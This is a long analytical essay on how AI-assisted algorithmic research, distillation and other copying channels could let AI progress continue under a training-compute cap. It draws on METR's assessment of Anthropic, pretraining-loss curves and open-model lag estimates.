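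According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. In the article that 机器之心 describes, Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Similarly, Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

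This is good evidence for Premise 3, with some qualifications. "Most" allows exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable families of models, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov also guesses that one version of Opus, a smaller model, learned partly from a Mythos model. If so, the compute used to train that version understates the compute needed to produce it, because it leaves out the training of the larger Mythos model, which a developer under a cap could not train.

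The threshold in the statement is also ten times the cap of 10^25 FLOP used in the examples here. Making up that difference would take one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and more than three years if it only doubles each year.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's total use of compute was growing quickly. You estimates that its spending on compute rises about fourfold a year, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic's record therefore supports the claim that progress can continue without larger runs, but not the claim that it can continue without more chips.

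McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other companies do, although Anthropic can't see their figures. If so, companies with equal training budgets would produce unequal models from the first day of a cap.

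## How much AI already speeds up algorithmic research

McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. How far that has already happened matters for Premise 2, because a leader under a cap would depend on the same kind of work. The evidence comes from small training tasks and from company-wide figures. On a small task, researchers can see exactly what an agent changed and how much that improved the result, but the improvement may disappear in a larger model. Company-wide figures cover the largest models, but they combine AI's contribution with the effects of hiring, new chips and other changes at the time.

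### Small training tasks

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in 2024, to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and has to reach a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to under three minutes by January 2025.

People found the most important early improvements. The third record cut the time from about 31 minutes to 25 by introducing Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, developed with several collaborators. The twelfth record, the biggest break in the trend, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to about 5 by using a tool called FlexAttention to skip parts of the attention calculation. New ideas were still appearing much later, such as Paired Head Attention, a change to the model's attention mechanism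 introduced in the 58th record.

AI agents did poorly at first. In 2025, researchers at Meta gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to match the next. Even with a written description of the change, the agents usually recovered less than half of the speed-up.

By 2026 agents could find improvements on their own. In March, Andrej Karpathy, the creator of nanochat, let an agent tune a small version of it for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. The kept changes also improved a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11% reduction took almost no human work, but most of the changes were better settings for methods people had already invented.

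Results like these are weak evidence about frontier research. An agent's idea may have come from its training data. The contest's public history lists only the ideas that worked, so it can't show how often agents' or people's ideas succeed. The models are also tiny. The original speedrun entry used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

Muon came from a very small contest, but it has also worked in a very large training run. The Chinese company Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Its benefit may have been smaller at that scale, though. When Stanford researchers compared optimizers in 2025, those of Muon's type trained a model with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned older optimizer, but a model with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast.

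**AlphaEvolve**, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was the best-known early case of AI improving the training of a frontier model. It used Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scored each version automatically and built on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, and Google used the result in real training runs, which showed that it worked at scale. But this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts a calculation's time by about 19%, which implies that this one took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

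Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The starting code must have been very inefficient to allow such a gain, and a company's real training code leaves much less room for improvement.

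Both results are optimizations, which would give a capped leader more chip time but not more effective compute. The public evidence that AI can directly improve training efficiency consists mostly of small refinements like Karpathy's 20 changes, and the MIT experiments suggest that many such refinements together yield less than their separate gains would imply.

### Anthropic's measures of its own research

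Company figures on AI's contribution range from 12-fold to less than twofold, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure for Anthropic in 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12x | How much faster employees think AI makes them at their own work |
| 8x | Code merged per engineer, compared with earlier years |
| More than 2x | One outside estimate of each researcher's total output |
| Just under 2x | The company's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its research |
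| 1.9x | How fast its benchmark scores rise, compared with the earlier trend |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 12-fold figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR, which reported the polls, treated them as very loose evidence. People tend to misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Even if the figure is right, someone who writes an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for the chips to run it. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same experiment compute gives about four times the progress.

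The amount of code is easier to measure but less closely related to research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and systems, and a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the increase in code into research output. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends on how much of the code is useful, as a simple version of the calculation shows. If coding makes up a third of research and output rises with the amount of code raised to the power of one third, eight times the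 code doubles output. But if half of all the code researchers now write is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and output rises only 1.6-fold.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring judgement. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are still coding tasks, however. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led only 26% of the research and development work a few months later.

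In August, Anthropic combined this evidence in a public risk report and said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, as Benzinga (2026) reported. The company said it was less confident than before because models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that further improvement hardly showed.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

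### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the most thorough look any outsider has had at AI's effect on a leading company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They didn't try the unreleased models.

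The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about two, but said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

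When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The evaluators suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's later progress look too fast, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace of progress before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, because they continue on the steeper path. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

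Some of the jump may have come from a larger training run, since Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and a leader under a compute cap would not get that part of the gain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But even if compute grows at its usual pace, companies increase the size of their training runs in steps, so benchmark scores can leap when a bigger model arrives.

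**Late arrival of reasoning training.** *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been slower than OpenAI to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If AI-driven research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't, and each company has doubled its pace only once.

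Epoch AI found some evidence that the first acceleration came from reasoning. The acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute, and did not appear on one coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

This explanation is harder to extend to Anthropic. Reinforcement learning was already raising the company's scores by early 2025, as the Sonnet models showed, so it isn't obvious why the break would come more than half a year later. If Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning, its pace should level off at about twice the old rate, whereas if AI is speeding up its research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

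METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI would then account for about 0.7, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from labour alone would require about 2.7 times as much research labour. That is in line with Kwa's estimate and far below what employees said in the polls.

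In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

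This suggests that AI has so far mostly relieved a shortage of engineering work. If so, the gains may slow once every idea worth trying gets an experiment, because research would then be limited by chips or good ideas. However, Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks test a finished model after reinforcement learning, usually with plenty of time to reason. Pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning and without reasoning time, so it separately shows how fast methods and training runs improve.

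OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%. A year of progress would raise that to about 51% at the pace of 2022 to early 2026, and to about 58% at the pace since then.

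The sevenfold acceleration depends on where one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. It also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

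Even if the numbers are right, they can't mean that efficiency began to improve seven times as fast. If loss falls by the same amount with each tenfold rise in effective compute, it can fall seven times as fast only if the yearly growth factor of effective compute is raised to the seventh power. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year before 2026 (fivefold from training compute and threefold from efficiency), it must have grown about 170-million-fold a year since then, which is implausible. Under a normal scaling law the required growth would be even larger, because each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

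More likely, the earlier period was unusually slow. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew only 1.5-fold a year until 2026, the later rate would be 17-fold a year, which is high but possible. This supports gw's explanation that a backlog of research and larger runs arrived together.

The dates also fit. The model known as Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one further scale-up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but considers it the leading explanation. On this account, AI contributed little, since people had done most of the research before the agents were any good.

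Changes in training data could also have lowered the loss. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a model trained on more code will probably do better on this test even if it improves less elsewhere.

### Anthropic's loss and the disagreement with benchmarks

Anthropic published its own curve in December 2026. In an update to its analysis, METR said that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes the difference partly to OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This is consistent with OpenAI's acceleration being partly a recovery from a slow period that Anthropic never had.

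The slopes are easier to compare than the losses because the companies test on different text, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, a company that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 140 reports 0.50. Anyone who based limits on loss would have to correct for this.

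Oddly, OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in 2026, but benchmarks don't. METR found no break at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own capability index. Three of its researchers offered an explanation in a short research note on 5 December, which had less review than METR's full reports. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason step by step. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss hardly changes.

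This would mean that from 2024 to 2025, reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's models to make better use of long reasoning, so scores rose while loss stayed almost flat. In 2026, pretraining would have improved quickly, while progress in the use of tokens may have slowed. The benchmark trend would have stayed smooth because one source of progress replaced the other. The first part agrees with what Kaplan says about Anthropic's models. The second is harder to check because nobody has published a good measure of how well each model uses its tokens.

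Pachocki puts more weight on pretraining. In his view, most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. If so, the recent fall in loss may lead to gains that benchmarks don't yet reflect. METR's note implies that neither the loss curve nor the benchmark curve reliably measures progress on its own.

### Google DeepMind's account

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

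Both companies say that AI writes most of their code, but only Anthropic reports a clear acceleration, which makes it harder to infer much from the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's agents may do more of the research around the code, or Google may have other bottlenecks. Google's index may also be less sensitive, or the late arrival of reasoning training that nostalgebraist describes may make Anthropic look faster than it is.

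Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different position a few weeks later. In an interview described in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed because ideas were getting harder to find. AI could then be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend. But the October report deserves more weight because it refers to measurements, while the interview gives no figure.

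### A faster company and faster progress at a fixed budget

All of these figures describe companies whose resources were growing. A cap would hold the training compute of each model constant, so what matters is how fast training efficiency rises by itself. A company can improve its models twice as fast without doubling the growth of training efficiency, and vice versa.

Arithmetic suggests that efficiency gains would have to speed up by more than the company's overall progress. In the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a year of fivefold growth in training compute adds about 0.27 units of capability, and a year of better methods adds 0.30. If the total rose 1.9 times as fast as before and training compute grew no faster, better methods would have to supply all of the increase, so their yearly contribution would have to become 2.7 times as large. The table converts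 this into yearly gains in efficiency.

| Overall pace, relative to the past | Required pace of better methods | Implied growth in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | 1.0x | 6x a year |
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 8x a year |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 23x a year |
| 1.9x | 2.7x | 120x a year |

If the last row converts METR's central estimate correctly, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow models with an effective compute above 10^27 within a year. That is twice the highest rate of algorithmic progress cited in *The Closing Window*, which is a reason to doubt the conversion. The statistical model attributes all gains not explained by training compute to better methods. Some of the gain in benchmark scores probably came from longer reasoning during the tests, and some from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, neither of which shows that a company could train the same model with a hundredth of the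 compute.

The table's range is also very wide. METR's alternative analyses go as low as 1.1, which implies hardly any change in efficiency growth. Uncertainty that seems moderate in the benchmark trend becomes very large in the efficiency ratio. A follower nine months behind would need about 4.8 times the leader's compute if efficiency grew 8-fold a year, but about 36 times if it grew 120-fold.

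A further problem with projecting Anthropic's speed-up onto a capped company is that limited compute may reduce how much extra research labour helps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link, because AI seems to have added much more labour than he expected given how much the models improved, but weaker evidence for the second. Progress about doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without such growth. But METR's findings are also consistent with a more moderate bottleneck that would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace.

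Anthropic's training runs and its supply of chips for experiments also kept growing while METR collected its data. If many methods help only at larger scale, some of the measured progress would end under a cap. METR found no serious bottleneck for the next year, which Davidson takes as slight evidence against this, but METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

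A company could measure the missing quantity directly by training a model on the same budget every few months, using its latest methods each time, and testing each model under a fixed allowance of inference. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would be a good start. Anthropic apparently has something similar already, since METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

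## How followers copy the leader's methods, and how long it takes

The nine-month lag in most of the examples so far was an assumption. Premise 4 depends on how long followers actually take to get hold of the leader's discoveries and put them to use.

A follower can copy a capability, which is something the leader's finished model can do, or the method that produced it. Suppose a leader finds a better way to filter training text, and its next model under the cap writes much better code. A follower that trains on that model's answers may get a model that codes nearly as well. But it still doesn't know how to filter the text, so when the leader improves again, the follower has to train on the new model's answers. A follower that learns the filtering method can use it in every later model and build on it.

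A model that codes well is also useful for research. Copying the capabilities of the leader's model may therefore help a follower find methods faster, but the follower still has to find them.

### What each channel transfers

| Channel | What the follower gets | Likely delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | The method, with details missing | Weeks to months | Leaders publish little |
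| Open weights | A finished model | None after release | No training data or recipe |
| Theft | A finished model, training code or both | Days to weeks | Out of date once the leader moves on |
| Staff moves | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Weeks to months | Out of date once the leader moves on |
| Independent rediscovery | The method | Months | Needs experiment compute |
| Distillation | Some of a model's capabilities | Weeks | Leader can block access |
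| Renting the leader's model | Research labour | None | Covers only models the leader sells |

These delays are rough, and there is very little public data on theft and staff moves.

Published papers describe methods, but rarely in enough detail for a reader to use them straight away. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) compares a paper to a lossy compression of the research behind it. Anyone who wants to replicate the research has to run experiments to fill in what the paper leaves out. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) checked whether 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code, data and trained weights. About 33% had all three, 44% lacked the weights, and 13% lacked the code.

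Useful methods spread through publication. DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in 2024, and two years later Falck and colleagues trained their own agent with a variant of it. But leaders can read followers' papers too. Epoch AI points out that the big companies still follow the academic literature, so publication favours followers less than one might think.

With open weights, a follower gets the entire model on the day of release and can use it as a research agent if it has enough chips, but the follower doesn't learn how to make the next model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examines includes the full data recipe. If better data accounts for much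 of recent progress, that recipe is what followers need most.

Stealing weights is similar, except that the follower may get a model the leader never released. The leader would then have no advantage in research agents until its next model is ready. Stolen training code would give the follower the leader's methods, but code written for one company's chips and tools can take a lot of work to run elsewhere.

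Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which details mattered. That knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. If the leader's efficiency grows ninefold a year and a researcher has to wait six months before joining a rival, the methods they remember will by then be a third as efficient as the leader's current ones.

People also move in both directions, so staff moves may help the leaders as much as the followers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay at the two American companies is still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

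Independent rediscovery is slower but hard to prevent. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, and some of these models took several times less compute to train.

Once a follower knows that something works, it can concentrate on that one idea, whereas the leader had to try many. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

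### Distilling and renting the leader's models

Distillation takes very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one, and that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with 10^11 active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the compute a follower could use under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

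How much capability a student model keeps after distillation depends on the task and the student's size. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into a model with 32 billion, the score on a mathematics test fell from 97.3% to 94.3%, and the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 71.5% to 62.1%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but 33.8% in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation across a broad range of skills makes training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times.

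Copying can also be fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The alleged scale has since grown. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen lab alone. China's commerce ministry called American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation baseless in both fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

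The distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the skills an automated researcher needs. A follower might therefore get better research agents out of distillation. But Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere. It also thinks distillation can't fully explain how models learn to reason in many different settings, because this usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower could end up with a model that scores almost as well as the leader's but is little better than its previous model at finding new training methods.

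Distillation from the leader's models makes the follower's training efficiency harder to measure. If the follower's own methods are a third as efficient as the leader's and distillation makes up the difference, the two companies look equally efficient. If the leader then cuts off access, the follower keeps the model it has, but it can't match the leader's next advance without developing better methods of its own.

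A follower can also rent the leader's public model and use it as a researcher. The follower gets the same quality of research labour as any other customer, though it learns none of the leader's methods this way. Falck and colleagues did something similar with Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that uses GPT-5.5 as a tool to write its code. GPT-5.5 is nearly 200 times as large as Faraday, by an outside estimate.

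Renting the leader's public model could keep a follower from being much slower at research. Suppose an agent based on the follower's own model does a tenth as much work as one based on the leader's best internal model, and an agent based on the leader's public model does half as much. If both companies have the same number of agents and the same experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that the leader progresses 3.5 times as fast as a follower that uses its own model, but only about 1.5 times as fast as one that rents.

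A follower that rents a rival's agents has to send its code and research plans to the rival's servers. It also pays the rival's profit margin, so the same budget gets it fewer agents. Some followers can't rent at all. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

### What slows copying

Secrecy hinders followers with few chips the most, because they can't run many tests. Karpathy's agent, described earlier, tried about 700 changes to a small model and kept 20. Suppose a leader does the same at a larger scale, and a follower has a twentieth of the leader's chips.

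| What the follower knows | Tests it needs | Time, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which 20 changes worked | 20 | 0.6x |
| That the 20 are among 100 candidates | 100 | 2.9x |
| Nothing | 700 | 20x |

With a full list, the follower could copy discoveries faster than the leader makes them, even with a twentieth as many chips. If it has only a rough idea of where to look, it needs almost three years to copy one year of the leader's work. The example assumes that both companies run tests of the same size and that chips are the only constraint.

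Followers that copy the leader's methods still have to run their own tests. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

**A lead made of many small improvements** is also hard to copy. A follower can learn one big idea from a rumour, such as training a model to reason before it answers, but not hundreds of settings that work only in combination. Some improvements also depend on things a follower doesn't have, so understanding the method isn't enough to copy them. For example, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead in agentic work by training directly on feedback from their own users.

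**Keeping models for internal use** completely prevents followers from distilling or renting them. Epoch AI expects that leaders could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Under a training cap, they would have a strong incentive to do so, because a leader whose advantage comes from automated research would otherwise be selling the tool that produces it. Internal use would not stop theft or prevent staff from leaving for followers, and followers that learned a model existed could still try to rediscover the methods behind it.

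### Reproducing methods from hints

AI could make copying much faster if agents can turn an incomplete description of a method into working code. This is the only part of automated research that should help followers more than the leader, because the leader has less to copy.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, report the Meta experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, which was an early test of this. Besides the code behind the last record, some agents received hints, which could be an outline of the new program, a description in plain language, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The score was the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered:

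share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 31 minutes to 25, an agent that reached 28 would have recovered half.

Across 19 such tasks, no agent recovered more than 20% on average without hints. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with the program outline and 46% with all three hints. However, DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the code. Agents had more trouble with later records, where the starting code was already heavily tuned.

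Zhao and colleagues then made the agent build on its own work instead of starting each task from the correct code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second, and nothing by the third.

A follower that has to copy a long series of discoveries, but captures only part of each gain, falls further and further behind the leader instead of trailing by a fixed delay. If it captures half of each gain, measured in doublings, its efficiency rises only threefold in a year when the leader's rises ninefold.

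Agents have improved a lot since that experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four newer models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. This was much harder than CORE-Bench, which recent models had already solved.

| What the agent received | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Paper, code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Paper, code and data | 27% |
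| Paper and data, but no code | 15% |

The last row is the closest to a follower's position, and its figure is low. In an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. The papers were different, so the comparison is loose.

These figures probably understate what a well-funded follower could do in late 2026. None of the four models was among the strongest available, and each had only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so most agents gave up early. They often wrote out the method without checking any of it against the numbers in the paper, which better training could fix. At a 15% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 80%. The true figure would be lower, since an agent that misunderstands a paper once will probably misunderstand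 it again.

Training for replication seems to help. Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, on 242 tasks in which it had one hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate a results figure that it couldn't see. On 68 new tasks from a different field, Faraday scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, which Faraday used as its coding tool. Another AI model assigned the scores, but in cases where that model preferred Faraday's work, human experts did too. A follower with limited resources could train a small specialist model in this way and rent a model such as GPT-5.5 for the coding.

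All of these tests concern published work. A follower trying to copy a leader's secret method may have only a rumour and the finished model's behaviour to work from, with no reported number to check its result against. Agents would probably do worse in that case. But the change since 2025 suggests that a given hint will become more useful every year, and that a leader that wants to protect its methods will have to reveal less and less.

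### Catch-up progress

Researchers sometimes distinguish two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the highest capability reachable with a fixed amount of compute.

Catch-up progress can be faster, because followers can distil the leader's models and already know what is possible. It is also easier to measure, because all the models already exist.

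One analysis from late 2025 estimated catch-up progress at roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, to measure how fast the requirement fell. The median across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold.

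Critics objected that the high figures came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later models could therefore match them with far less. The figures would then measure how fast others catch up with Meta or xAI, but not with the developers that use compute best.

The objection was mostly wrong about the numbers. Without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection.

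Another problem is that the estimate varied widely by score: it was about 30,000-fold a year at one score and twofold at another, where it was based on two models released five weeks apart. Newer models may also fit the benchmarks more closely, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference, which the analysis didn't count. It also left out many closed models because their training compute is secret. The analysis's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The critic expected a drop of about 13-fold in the compute needed for one score, so the two forecasts were not far apart.

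If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in about ten months. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than seven. Both rates are for the most efficient developer at each moment, so a typical follower would take longer.

A high catch-up rate does not by itself close the gap, because a follower is catching up with where the leader used to be. The rate may also depend on the outputs of the leader's models. If much of the catch-up comes from distillation, the rate would fall sharply once the leader stopped selling its models.

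### Lags at the end of 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far behind each major open-weight model is by finding the first day a public closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch.

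The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the public benchmarks probably understate how far followers lag.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Combined index on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
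| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can finish (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, slightly less than the current four. But Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

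A single release can also change the estimated lag. By yaroslavvb's measure, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month later and was 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind by Raschka's measure.

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. How often a follower releases models therefore matters as much as how far behind each model is at launch.

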